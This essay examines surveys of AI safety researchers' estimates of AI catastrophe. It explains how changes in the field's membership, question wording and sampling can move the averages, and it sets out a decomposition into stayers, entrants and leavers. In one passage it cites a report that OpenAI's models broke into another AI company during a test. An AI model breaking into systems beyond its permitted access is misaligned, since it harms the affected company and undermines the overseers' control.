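# Changing membership of the AI safety community and trends in its estimates of AI catastrophe

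## The surveys of catastrophe probability and the ways an average can move

The AI safety community is the loosely defined group of people who work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, through technical research, governance or strategy. Since 2020, people in or close to the community have surveyed its members several times on how likely an existential catastrophe is, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The median answer was 10% in August 2020. A survey in May 2021 had two questions, with median answers of 20% and 30%. In February 2026 the median was 25%.

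The estimates jumped within a year of the first survey and have stayed high since. This might reflect a real rise in worry, but nobody can tell from these numbers whether any individual became more or less worried. The surveys asked different questions of different groups of people, and the groups were small enough for a handful of replies to affect the results.

| Date of survey | Number of answers | Headline median |
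|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 75 | 10% |
| May 2021 | 44 | 20% and 30% (two questions) |
| February 2026 | 59 | 25% |

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, apc and Schuett, 2021) reports on the August 2020 survey, which included a question about an existential catastrophe due to AI at any point in the future. The two questions in May 2021 were about the chance that the future loses a drastic share of its potential value, either because humanity does too little technical safety research (20%) or because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them intended (30%). In February 2026 the organisers asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, without mentioning AI.

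Differences of this kind can be large. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post on the August 2020 results, the same respondents gave a median of about 10% for a catastrophe at any time, about 5% for one in the next fifty years, and about 25% for one in a world that makes no directed effort to prevent it. These medians span 20 percentage points, as much as the whole published series from 2020 to 2026.

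### What the numbers are

Each answer is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, given as a probability. P(doom) is the informal name for a person's credence that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term was insider vocabulary until September 2026. That month, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then publicly backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%.

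Hubinger named an event and a date, which most people don't do. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed making vague expert predictions more precise by tying them to something objective and setting a deadline. "Doom" on its own has neither. In 2025, for example, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the same 25% as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Anyone who compiled a table of P(doom) figures from the second source would credit Amodei with a much grimmer view of extinction than his quoted words support.

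Some movement between two surveys could also come from the same people giving different numbers on different days. The essay *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* argues that giving a probability in a survey is weak evidence that a person has a stable view of the outcome. Many respondents in May 2021 said that their answers were uncertain or that they might give a different figure after more thought.

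The choice of average matters too. Suppose five researchers answer 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The median is 10% and the mean is about 25%. If the most pessimistic researcher lowers their estimate to 40%, the mean drops to about 15% and the median stays the same. Real answers are also lopsided. Individual estimates in the August 2020 survey ranged from 0.1% to 100%, and in February 2026 the mean was 34% and the median 25%. Comparing the median of one survey with the mean of the next can therefore show a rise where there was none.

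A median can also depend on the answers of very few people. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish machine-learning papers. In its latest round, 51% of respondents gave the worst outcomes a chance of at least 10%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. If one or two in every hundred respondents had answered a little lower, the median would have fallen below 10%.

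### Samples, panels and composition

A repeated cross-section surveys a fresh sample each time, like an opinion poll that calls a thousand new voters every month. A panel surveys the same people each time. If fifty voters in a panel switch party, the pollster can identify them and ask why. With fresh samples, the pollster sees only the net change, which might come from voters switching or from young voters joining the electoral roll and old ones dying.

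The AI Impacts surveys are mainly a repeated cross-section. In *How bad a future do ML researchers expect*, Grace (2023) printed every respondent's answer from 2022 and then every answer from 2016, so that readers could see "how things have changed". She thought the most notable change was a new block of respondents at the pessimistic end of the 2022 chart. These could be established researchers who had grown alarmed over six years or people who entered the field after 2016 already alarmed, and the two charts would look the same either way. The three surveys of the safety community are not even repeated cross-sections, since separate organisers ran them with different questions and invitation lists.

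A survey's sampling frame is the list of people its organisers invite. Portfolio reports that, for its December 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 e-mail addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 in six leading machine-learning and AI venues. Researchers whose employers had stopped publishing in those venues were not on the list, however much they knew about frontier systems. AI Impacts thinks that staff of frontier AI companies are probably underrepresented because the companies have published less and less there in recent years. The population on the list can therefore change even if the organisers keep the same rule for building it.

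Not everyone invited to a survey replies, either. AI Impacts received 2,052 responses, a response rate of about 10%. Non-response bias arises when the people who answer hold different views from those who were invited but did not. Astral Codex Ten plausibly suggests that in the early surveys of AI experts in general, the least speculative-minded might have thought the whole issue stupid and never returned the form. About 38% of the people invited in May 2021 answered, and the organiser warned that some people's views might have made them more or less likely to respond.

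A composition effect is a change in a group's average caused by a change in who belongs to it. Every pupil in a school gets a year older each year, but the average age barely changes because the oldest leave and younger children join. Turnover can also change the average when no individual changes. If five researchers put the probability of AI catastrophe at 50% and five put it at 10%, the mean is 30%. If five newcomers then join, all at 10%, the mean falls to about 23% even though nobody has changed their mind.

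Gaps of that size and larger exist inside the safety community, which consists of subcommunities with their own institutions and typical views. In May 2021, the median answer to the question about too little safety research was 80% among respondents from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation known for its pessimism, and 10% among everyone else, according to figures in *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, a discussion thread about the results. A few more or fewer replies from MIRI would have shifted the overall average a good deal.

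### Who counts as a member

No register, licence or professional body defines who counts as an AI safety researcher. Laboratory staff such as Hubinger plainly belong. So, presumably, does Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board and safety committee in September 2026. Academics who study alignment and policy staff at think tanks and foundations also belong. Membership is less clear for professional forecasters, who estimate the risk without working to reduce it, and for advocates who campaign for a pause in AI development, who work to reduce the risk but mostly don't do research.

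Whether forecasters count as members of the community affects its average estimate. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a September 2026 Bloomberg article, gives Forecasting Research Institute medians for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's population by the end of the century. The median was 5% among AI experts and 2.4% among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The median of a mixed sample would fall between these, depending on each group's share.

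Survey organisers have defined the community differently. The August 2020 invitations went to safety and governance organisations but not to OpenAI or DeepMind, while the May 2021 organiser included both. Membership can be unclear even within one survey. In 2021 a representative of one institute passed the questions on to a broad group of colleagues, of whom he thought five to eight might not count, so the total number of invitees, about 117, was partly a guess. The panel of 15 "alignment researchers" recruited for *Community polls on alignment controversies II* included Scott Alexander, who writes the Astral Codex Ten blog, and Jeff Sebo of New York University. The pollsters also reported that people had "very different intuitions" about where the alignment community stands on the issues in the poll, which may partly reflect disagreement about who is in the community.

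Of the choices about whom to count as a member of the AI safety community, whether to include academic machine learning researchers probably matters most. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts who are highly skilled in machine learning have had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Counting them all as members would make the community many times larger and, on most survey evidence, less worried. The February 2026 survey covered a narrower group, the attendees of a summit for leaders in the field. One critic objected that the invitees came from a single cluster of like-minded institutions and guessed that the cluster accounted for about 30% of the thinking on the subject.

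People's beliefs about AI risk help determine whether they join the AI safety community, which makes it a strange population to track over time. People who worry about the present harms of AI and do not expect human-level systems soon often call themselves AI ethicists, and they are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. Astral Codex Ten notes the same selection in the August 2020 sample, which consisted of people who were already concerned and had dedicated their careers to the problem. Their average estimate was bound to be higher than that of AI experts at large.

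### Four explanations for a moving average

When the median of one survey differs from the median of the next, at least four things could have happened.

- Individuals updated. The same people hold different credences than before, because an argument persuaded them or an event surprised them.
- The population changed. The community took in people whose credences differ from those of older members, or lost people whose credences differ from those of the members who stayed.
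- The surveys reached different people. The community may be just as it was, but the organisers invited other institutions, or another sort of member replied.
- The question changed, in its event, its deadline or its assumptions.

Chance adds some movement under all four headings, particularly with 44 or 59 answers.

Question wording is the easiest of these explanations to underrate. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes four versions of the question about extinction or something similar in the 2023 survey. Three gave a median of 5% and one gave 10%. AI Impacts fairly treats this as a sign that the result is robust, since the median researcher gave at least a 5% chance on every wording. But a careless comparison across wordings could show the median doubling even within a single year's data. Some critics also suspect that the questions are slanted. AI Impacts has received money from Effective Altruism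 Funds, part of a philanthropic movement whose backers have supported campaigns on existential risk from AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that this has led some researchers to suggest that the movement influenced the questions. A constant slant would raise every round by a similar amount, so it would distort the level more than the trend.

Wording cannot explain every difference, though. Portfolio reports that the median on the general question, which was comparable in both years, rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. Respondents may have updated their views, the mix of respondents may have changed, or both.

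### Why the difference matters

People cite trends in experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe as evidence about AI. If researchers who once thought catastrophe unlikely now think it more likely after looking at new arguments or incidents, outsiders have reason to reconsider too. But if the average rose because the field recruited people who were already worried, the rise is evidence about recruitment and only very weak evidence about AI. A flat average is equally ambiguous, because steady recruitment of less worried people could hide growing alarm among longtime members.

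Press coverage in 2026 has mostly assumed the first reading. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier development. He presents this as a sign that unease is "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners". But the survey can't show a change without an earlier one that asked the same kind of researcher the same question, because the majority could have existed for years.

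Statements by named people avoid the composition problem, but each covers only one person. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano "now sees" a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Measuring how much his view changed would require an earlier statement from him about the same event and period. The people journalists quote in a month of alarm are also not a random sample of the field.

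Overlooking when a survey was taken can also mislead readers. According to Insider.gr, the people who predict disaster seemed to be losing the argument for most of two years, until OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The article then gives the Forecasting Research Institute's medians as the best available estimate of the danger. The institute collected those answers in late spring, before the disclosure, so they cannot reflect its effect. All three surveys of the safety community also predate the disclosure, and the latest closed in February.

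## Splitting a change into stayers, entrants and leavers

Anyone who knew the full membership of the AI safety community at two dates, and each member's estimate of AI catastrophe, could divide the change in the community's average estimate exactly into three parts. The first comes from stayers, who belong at both dates and may have changed their minds. The second comes from entrants, who belong only at the later date and may differ from the people they join. The third comes from leavers, who belong only at the earlier date and may have differed from the people who stayed. The division is arithmetic, so it holds whatever made people join, leave or change their minds.

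### The identity for means

Let M1 and M2 be the group's mean credence at the earlier and later dates, and let S1 and S2 be the stayers' means at those dates. L1 is the leavers' mean at the earlier date, and E2 is the entrants' mean at the later date. Leavers make up a share *l* of the group at the earlier date, and entrants make up a share *e* at the later date.

At the earlier date the group consists of stayers and leavers, so its mean is a weighted average of theirs:

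M1 = (1 − *l*) × S1 + *l* × L1 = S1 − *l*(S1 − L1)

The right-hand version starts from the stayers' mean and subtracts whatever the leavers' presence takes off it. At the later date the group consists of stayers and entrants:

M2 = (1 − *e*) × S2 + *e* × E2 = S2 + *e*(E2 − S2)

Subtracting M1 from M2 gives the identity:

M2 − M1 = (S2 − S1) + *e*(E2 − S2) + *l*(S1 − L1)

The term S2 − S1 is the change in the stayers' mean, and only this term measures updating. The entrants' term is the gap between entrants and stayers at the later date, multiplied by the entrants' share. The leavers' term is the gap between leavers and stayers at the earlier date, multiplied by the leavers' share, with the sign reversed because the average rises when people who were less worried than the rest leave. Entrants whose mean matches the stayers' don't affect the average, however many there are.

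### Two invented fields

Suppose a field has 400 people, of whom 100 later leave. The leavers initially put the chance of catastrophe at 15% on average and the 300 stayers put it at 25%, so the field's mean is 22.5%. Over the same period 800 people join, which brings the field to 1,100 members. Leavers made up 25% of the old field, and entrants make up about 73% of the new one.

In case A, no stayer's views change, and the entrants average 35%. In case B, the stayers' mean rises to 30%, and the entrants average 12%. The split is easier to follow if we treat the leavers as going first, the stayers as reconsidering next and the entrants as arriving last.

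| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean at the earlier date | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Leavers go | +2.5 points | +2.5 points |
| Stayers change their minds | 0 | +5.0 points |
| Entrants arrive | +7.3 points | −13.1 points |
| Mean at the later date | 32.3% | 16.9% |

In case A, no individual changed their estimate, but somebody who saw only the two averages would probably report that researchers had grown much more alarmed. In case B, the people with the longest experience of the subject became more worried, but the same observer would report that the alarm was fading.

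The stayers' term is a net figure. If half the stayers in case A had raised their estimates by ten points and the other half had lowered theirs by ten, the term would still be zero.

### Why the baseline matters

The identity comes from the economics of firms. An industry's productivity is an average over its firms, and it can rise because existing firms improve, more productive firms open or less productive ones close. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, derived the three-part split for this problem. Two earlier methods instead compared every group with a single baseline. Griliches and Regev (1995) used the average of the industry's productivity at the two dates, and Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001) used its productivity at the earlier date.

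All three methods add up to the same total, but they can disagree badly about the parts. Here is case B under each of them, in percentage points, with small differences from rounding:

| Method | Stayers | Entrants | Leavers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melitz and Polanec | +5.0 | −13.1 | +2.5 | −5.6 |
| Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan | +0.2 | −7.6 | +1.9 | −5.6 |
| Griliches and Regev | −1.2 | −5.6 | +1.2 | −5.6 |

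The stayers in case B became five points more worried, but their contribution is negative under the Griliches and Regev baseline. Their share of the field fell from 75% to 27%. Because they are more worried than the baseline, this fall lowers their contribution by more than their increased worry raises it.

Melitz and Polanec chose their baselines so that each term has a counterfactual meaning. The stayers' term is the change that would have occurred with no entry or exit. The entrants' term is the difference their presence makes at the later date. They test the older methods on an imaginary economy in which all firms are identical and grow at the same rate, and some firms replace others. Entry adds nothing to growth in this economy, but both older methods give it a positive contribution.

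The same thing happened in Slovenian manufacturing, where labour productivity rose by about 50 log points (hundredths of a natural logarithm) between 1995 and 2000. New firms were less productive than surviving ones throughout, so Melitz and Polanec find that entry lowered this growth by 2.3 points. Under the two older methods, entry raised it by 4.1 or 9.9 points, because the newcomers of 2000, like nearly all firms by then, were more productive than the industry had been in 1995. An analyst who compared new AI safety researchers with the field's average of five years earlier would make the same mistake.

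An industry's average gives big firms more weight, so it can move when market share shifts between surviving firms. A field's average counts each researcher once, but in a survey, changes in response rates can have the same effect as shifts in market share. If one institute's response rate rises relative to the others', its staff gain weight in the average even if nobody has joined or left the field. An "entrant" to a survey is also not necessarily new to the field. The August 2020 invitations left out OpenAI, so someone who had worked there for ten years could appear as an entrant in a later survey.

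### What two cross-sections leave open

Two cross-sectional surveys supply M1 and M2, but neither reports the four group means in the identity, and very different values of those means can produce the same pair of averages. In case A, the field's mean rises from 22.5% to 32.3% while the stayers remain at 25% and the entrants average 35%. The mean would also reach 32.3% if the stayers had risen to 65% and the entrants averaged 20%, or if the stayers had fallen to 5% and the entrants averaged 42.5%.

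We can still bound the stayers' mean, because every credence lies between 0 and 100%. Suppose the later survey finds a mean of 30% and entrants are 20% of the field. If every entrant answered 0, the stayers' mean would be 30/0.8, or 37.5%. If every entrant answered 100%, entrants would contribute 20 points to the overall mean and stayers the other 10, so the stayers' mean would be 10/0.8, or 12.5%. The stayers' mean therefore lies between 12.5% and 37.5%. If it was 25% in the earlier survey, it may have risen or fallen by as much as 12.5 points, and we cannot tell which from the survey.

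If entrants make up 73% of the field, a later mean of 30% places no limit on the stayers' mean. The stayers' mean could be 100% if the entrants averaged about 4%, or 0% if the entrants averaged about 41%. This happens whenever the entrants' share is at least as large as both the later mean and 100% minus that mean, so for a mean of 30% the threshold is 70%.

Ruling out implausible extremes, such as every entrant to AI safety putting the risk at zero, narrows the range for the stayers less than one might hope. Suppose an analyst is confident that the entrants' mean lies between 20% and 40%. If entrants make up 73% of the community, the stayers' mean can still be anywhere from 3% to 57%. Entrants then outnumber stayers by 2.7 to 1, so each percentage point of error about the entrants' mean becomes 2.7 points of error about the stayers' mean. If entrants make up 20%, the same error becomes only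 a quarter of a point.

Head counts at two dates set a minimum for the entrants' share, even if nobody knows how many people left. A field that grows from 400 to 1,100 must contain at least 700 entrants, or 64% of its members, and more if anyone has left. If nobody has left and the field's mean estimate is 30%, the stayers' mean could be anywhere from 0 to 82.5%. The faster the real field has grown, the less its averages can show about whether anyone changed their mind.

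These ranges assume that each survey measured its average perfectly and that the stayers' earlier mean, S1, is known, which it usually isn't. If the whole field's earlier mean was 22.5% and a quarter of the field was about to leave, S1 could be anywhere from 0 to 30%. Combined with the range of 12.5% to 37.5% for S2, this means the stayers' change could be anywhere from −17.5 to +37.5 points.

### Medians do not split this way

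The surveys of AI safety researchers have mostly published medians. A group's overall mean can be calculated from the means and shares of its parts, but calculating its median generally requires the individual answers.

The overall median cannot be calculated from the medians and shares of stayers and entrants alone. If three stayers all answer 20% and three entrants answer 20%, 40% and 90%, the subgroup medians are 20% and 40%, and the overall median is 20%. If the stayers instead answer 10%, 20% and 40% and the entrants all answer 40%, the subgroup medians are the same, but the overall median is 40%. The overall median must lie between the subgroup medians, which helps when they are close together.

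There are two ways around the problem. The first is to track the share of people who give at least a certain probability. The identity applies exactly to a share because a share is a mean of ones and zeros. For example, 51% of AI Impacts respondents answered 10% or more. With the right data, an analyst could divide any change in that share among stayers, entrants and leavers, which they could not do with the median. The second way is to recompute the median for the stayers alone at each date and compare the results. This isolates updating, but the rest of the change does not divide neatly between entrants and leavers.

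Some statisticians prefer to convert probabilities to log-odds, which spreads out the small ones, before averaging them. The identity also holds on that scale, but it fails if any answer is exactly 0 or 100%, and at least one respondent in August 2020 answered 100%.

### Holding the mix fixed

When a survey records something about each respondent, such as their type of employer, analysts can reweight the answers to keep the mix the same from one date to the next. Suppose half the answers in the first survey come from laboratory staff, whose estimates of the chance of catastrophe average 10%, and half from independent researchers, whose estimates average 50%. The overall mean is 30%. In the second survey, laboratory staff average 15% and independent researchers 55%, but laboratory staff now supply 80% of the answers. The overall mean falls seven points to 23%, although each group's mean rose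 by five. Weighting the two groups equally in the second survey gives a mean of 35%, five points higher than in the first.

In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa showed how to divide the difference between two such rates into a rate component and a composition component. The rate component is the change in each group's rate times its average share over the two dates, summed across groups. The composition component is the change in each group's share times its average rate, summed the same way. In the example, the rate component is +5 points and the composition component is −12, which add up to the −7 in the raw averages. Epidemiologists had long used reweighting to adjust death rates for differences in age. In their history of the technique, Keiding and Clayton describe how regression models, which compare like with like directly, eventually dominated the field.

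Reweighting also works for medians, because a weighted list of answers still has a middle value. However, it can correct only for recorded traits. If the laboratory staff in the second survey are mostly new hires whose views differ from their predecessors', matching the laboratories' share does not correct for that difference. Reweighting can also give a few answers a large influence. If the second survey had 50 answers, the ten from independents would each count two and a half times, so a single unusual answer could move the result by several points. Both limits matter for the safety surveys, which had at most 75 answers.

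Kitagawa's method also requires every group to exist at both dates. Employer types do, but entrants have no rate at the earlier date and leavers have none at the later date. The turnover identity therefore compares entrants with stayers at the later date, and leavers with stayers at the earlier date.

### Cohorts

Sociologists face the turnover problem in whole nations, where the young replace the dead. Their advantage is that a person's birth year never changes. Surveys in 1980 and 2000 can both sample Americans born in the 1940s, and although the individuals differ, the cohort is nearly the same set of people. In 1989 the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh used this to divide a trend in two by regressing answers on survey year and birth year. The survey-year coefficient, multiplied by the time elapsed, estimates the change within cohorts. The birth-year coefficient, multiplied by the rise in the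 population's average birth year, estimates the effect of replacement. Fosse, in *Dissecting the Lexis Table*, places this work in a tradition going back to a 1965 essay by the demographer Norman Ryder.

The nearest equivalent for AI safety would be the year a person joined the field. If the later survey asked for it, analysts could identify the stayers, who were already members at the earlier date. That gives S2 but not S1, since nobody answering the earlier survey knew whether they would leave. S2 minus M1 is the stayers' change plus the leavers' term. In case B this would be 7.5 points, of which only five are updating. The problem is smaller for birth cohorts because death rarely depends on a person's opinions, whereas a researcher may well leave AI safety because of what they think about the risk.

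Regression on joining year also cannot separate the effect of experience from the effect of having joined in a particular year without a further assumption, because the survey year and the joining year together determine how long a person has been a member. Studies of age, period and birth cohort have faced the same problem for decades. The review *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* recommends bounds in the tradition of the economist Charles Manski, the approach used for the ranges for the stayers' mean above.

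### Replacement and persuasion in ordinary opinion

Public opinion can shift because individuals change their minds or because the population's membership changes. There is no single figure for how much each contributes, partly because researchers have measured different things. *Testing the Demographic Theory of Attitude Change*, a report on US data from 1972 to 1996, found that shifts in the population's make-up could explain about a third of the change in the typical attitude, and seldom all of any trend. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* (Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey, 2024) used repeated cross-sections on 56 questions in eight countries. It compared a model that uses only each person's birth cohort with one that also lets each cohort's views change over time. For American views on homosexuality, which have changed a great deal, the birth-cohort model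 had about 67% of the larger model's explanatory power. That is a ratio of variance explained, not the share of the change that came from cohort replacement, but both processes clearly mattered.

Panels give more direct evidence. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) examined 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that interviewed three panels of adults three times each between 2006 and 2014. They looked at people who changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If such changes last, the second answer should predict the third better than the first does, but if people's answers only fluctuate around a settled view, the first two should predict the third equally well.

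One question asked whether a woman who becomes pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 switched between the first and second interviews. If all of them had been switching at random, about half, or 129, would have given the new answer again at the third interview. In fact 147 did. The surplus of about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, is the only evidence of lasting change on that question. The pair found no evidence of lasting change on about 40% of the questions, and it never exceeded 5% of the sample on any question. The clearest case of real persuasion was on questions about gay rights.

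Vaisey and Kiley's follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), used a different statistical method and analysed each question in each panel separately. A model of settled views fitted better in 71% of the 536 cases and a model of lasting change in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. Neither this method nor their earlier one can measure what proportion of people changed.

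The main reply, *Change in personal culture over the life course (2023)*, found strong support for lasting change in adults, although the changes are small compared with the stable differences between people. Much of the disagreement seems to be about whether small changes count as change. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* describes the dispute in roughly this way and measures the size of the change instead. Across 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries, it found that change within people was common but generally small.

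AI safety is a young field that recruits heavily, so turnover should shift its averages far more than it shifts a country's. But turnover need not explain most of the movement, because researchers may also change their minds. Opinions in the General Social Survey were mostly stable, but the exceptions look a good deal like opinions about AI. Confidence in the executive branch of the US government showed strong evidence of lasting change in the panel where a new president took office between the first two interviews, and much less in the panel that fell entirely within one administration. The question's wording stayed the same while the administration it referred to changed. AI also changes between surveys, so researchers who revise their risk estimates as systems improve would be behaving much like those respondents.

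The 2020 test also cannot detect updating when everybody moves in the same direction by the same amount, because the model's intercept absorbs the shift. If an incident raised every researcher's credence by ten points, the test would detect no updating, although the stayers' term in the identity would include all ten points.

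## How much of the field is new

The 400 and 1,100 in the arithmetic above are Stephen McAleese's estimates, from posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion sites that many AI safety researchers read. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) gives about 300 full-time technical researchers and 100 non-technical ones, who work on governance, policy or strategy. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives about 600 technical and 500 non-technical.

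### Counting by organisation

McAleese lists every AI safety organisation he can find, estimates the staff of each and adds them up in full-time equivalents, so two people who each work 20 hours a week count as one. In 2022 he read staff pages, asked people who worked at the organisations, and counted the people named on safety publications from DeepMind and OpenAI. He also checked who had posted over six months on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical research, and found about 80 people who belonged to none of the listed groups, such as independent researchers and doctoral students. Before rounding, his totals were 277 technical and 86 non-technical full-time equivalents.

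In 2025 he used Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, to find organisations, then checked their websites, LinkedIn and publications himself. He told a reader who asked that the final number for each organisation was "an intuitive guess". His new totals were 604 technical and 500 non-technical staff.

McAleese reports that technical staff have grown by about 21% a year and non-technical staff by about 30%. The first rate looks low for a group that doubled in three years, which takes 26% a year. The reason is that his 2025 model gives each organisation its present staff from the year it was founded. The model counts Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers from 2010, for example, so its curve starts too high and rises too slowly. One reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* on LessWrong remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of research in 2015. The model has about 50, and McAleese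 agreed that this was too many. The two head counts are a better guide than the fitted curve to how many people are new.

### The minimum share of entrants

| | 2022 | 2025 | Minimum share who are new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 50% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 80% |
| Whole field | 400 | 1,100 | 64% |

These minimums assume that nobody left after 2022. If half of the 2022 members left, entrants make up 82% of the whole field.

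Nobody seems to have tallied departures from AI safety, but there are figures for a much larger population that also roughly doubled. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) traced everyone who posted a computer-science paper to the preprint server arXiv in 2021 or 2025. The number of authors rose from about 156,000 to 309,000, and 66% of the 2025 authors had first posted after 2021. Growth alone would have made only half of them new, but 56% of the 2021 authors posted nothing in 2025. Another 12% of the 2025 authors had posted before 2021 but not during it, so a comparison of only the two years would count them as new too.

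If AI safety had lost members at the same rate, 84% of the 2025 field would be new. This estimate is probably too high, since salaried researchers presumably leave their field less often than authors go a year without publishing. Li and colleagues also found that about three-quarters of newcomers to arXiv's computer-science section had already published elsewhere, so someone new to a field may already have years of research experience.

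McAleese's estimate for 2022 ranges from 140 to 761 people. With 1,100 people in the field in 2025, the minimum share who joined after 2022 could be anywhere from 31% to 87%.

### What the counts leave out

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) objected under the 2025 post that McAleese had measured "the number of people working at AI safety organizations". Many academics work on safety without using the label, and the list also leaves out some Chinese groups. Leaving these people out can make the minimum share too high or too low, depending on when they started. If 400 uncounted academics were working on safety in both years, the minimum falls to 47%. If their number grew from 100 to 500, it rises to 69%. In *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, a thread about his first estimate, McAleese suspected that academic safety research had grown faster than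 the new organisations.

A LessWrong reader pointed out that McAleese's second post gives higher figures for past years than his first did, as if he kept finding people who had long worked on safety. Projecting those revisions forward, the reader thought the 2025 count might be too low by 50% to 100%. McAleese said the revisions came from a longer list of organisations and the change of model. But anyone he missed in 2022 and found in 2025 looks like a new entrant, which makes the field seem newer than it is.

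Some of the field's apparent growth certainly comes from counting more existing organisations rather than from people joining the field. A dozen non-technical organisations on the 2025 list, with 123 staff between them, already existed in 2022 but are missing from that year's count. They include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which work on the social effects of AI. In 2022 McAleese defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk, and by that definition it was reasonable to leave them out.

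Using only the 2025 lists avoids this problem. If every organisation on them that existed in 2022 already had its 2025 staff, the field would have had 680 members in 2022, and 38% of the 2025 field would have to be new. This figure is deliberately low, because some of the older organisations have grown a lot. Anthropic's safety staff, for example, went from 15 to 40 in McAleese's counts. Even if only 38% of the field were entrants, a later mean of 30% would be compatible with a stayers' mean anywhere from 0 to 48%.

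Undercounting at the AI companies, by contrast, probably lowers the estimated share of entrants. Readers put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people, not 30, and thought Anthropic's figure was surprisingly small. The non-technical list has no row for Anthropic. These companies have expanded quickly, so most of the missing staff are probably recent hires.

The 2025 list also has no row for independent researchers, while the 2022 list counted 80. If there were still 80 in 2025, the minimum would rise slightly, to 66%.

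McAleese also counted some people who work on things other than AI safety. In 2025 he counted 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute, but a member of its staff replied that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the risks of transformative AI. He had counted four there in 2022, so most of the centre's apparent growth comes from a looser count. Removing people who work on other things lowers the share of the field that is new.

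### Papers at the main conferences

The change is more dramatic in published papers. In 2026, researchers used a language model to identify the AI safety papers among all 55,794 accepted since 2019 by the three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), based on their titles and abstracts.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
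| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (before NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% |

Between 2022 and 2025 the number of safety papers grew more than fifteenfold, while McAleese's count of technical staff roughly doubled. Most of the extra papers seem to come from people not included in his count. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a verified link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable text had one, although the search probably missed some links. Nobody counted the authors, but if their number grew only fivefold, a third as much as the number of papers, at least 80% of the 2025 authors were new to the subject since 2022.

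The conference count leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears, and it captures little governance work. It includes only 26 policy papers over eight years, although McAleese counts about 500 people doing non-technical work. It also overcounts in places, because a paper on a narrow kind of robustness can qualify even if its authors have never considered catastrophe.

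Papers are also a poor guide to membership. In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) built a dataset of AI safety and ethics papers in which 4,564 authors, about 22% of the total, had written more than one paper and about 16,000 had written only one. A survey that invited everyone on such a list would mostly reach people who wrote about safety only occasionally.

### From research institutes to evaluators and advocates

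Both the number of people in the field and the kind of work they do have changed. In 2022 the largest employers on McAleese's technical list were CHAI (25 people), DeepMind (20) and OpenAI (20). In 2025 they were the UK government's AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40) and METR (31), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do.

| Specialism | Staff in 2025 | Of whom at organisations founded since 2023 |
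|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (studying how models work internally) | 122 | 65 |
| Evaluations (testing models for dangerous abilities) | 100 | 100 |
| Advocacy | 79 | 46 |
| Agent foundations (mathematical theory of ideal agents) | 8 | 1 |

These totals are rough because McAleese gives each organisation one label on each list. All 40 of Anthropic's technical staff count as interpretability researchers, for instance.

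Government bodies are the most obvious addition. The AI Security Institute has 75 people across the two lists, the European AI Office has 50 and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has 10. Together they employ about one in eight of the people McAleese counted, and none of the three bodies existed in 2022. Campaign groups such as Pause AI and ControlAI are almost as new.

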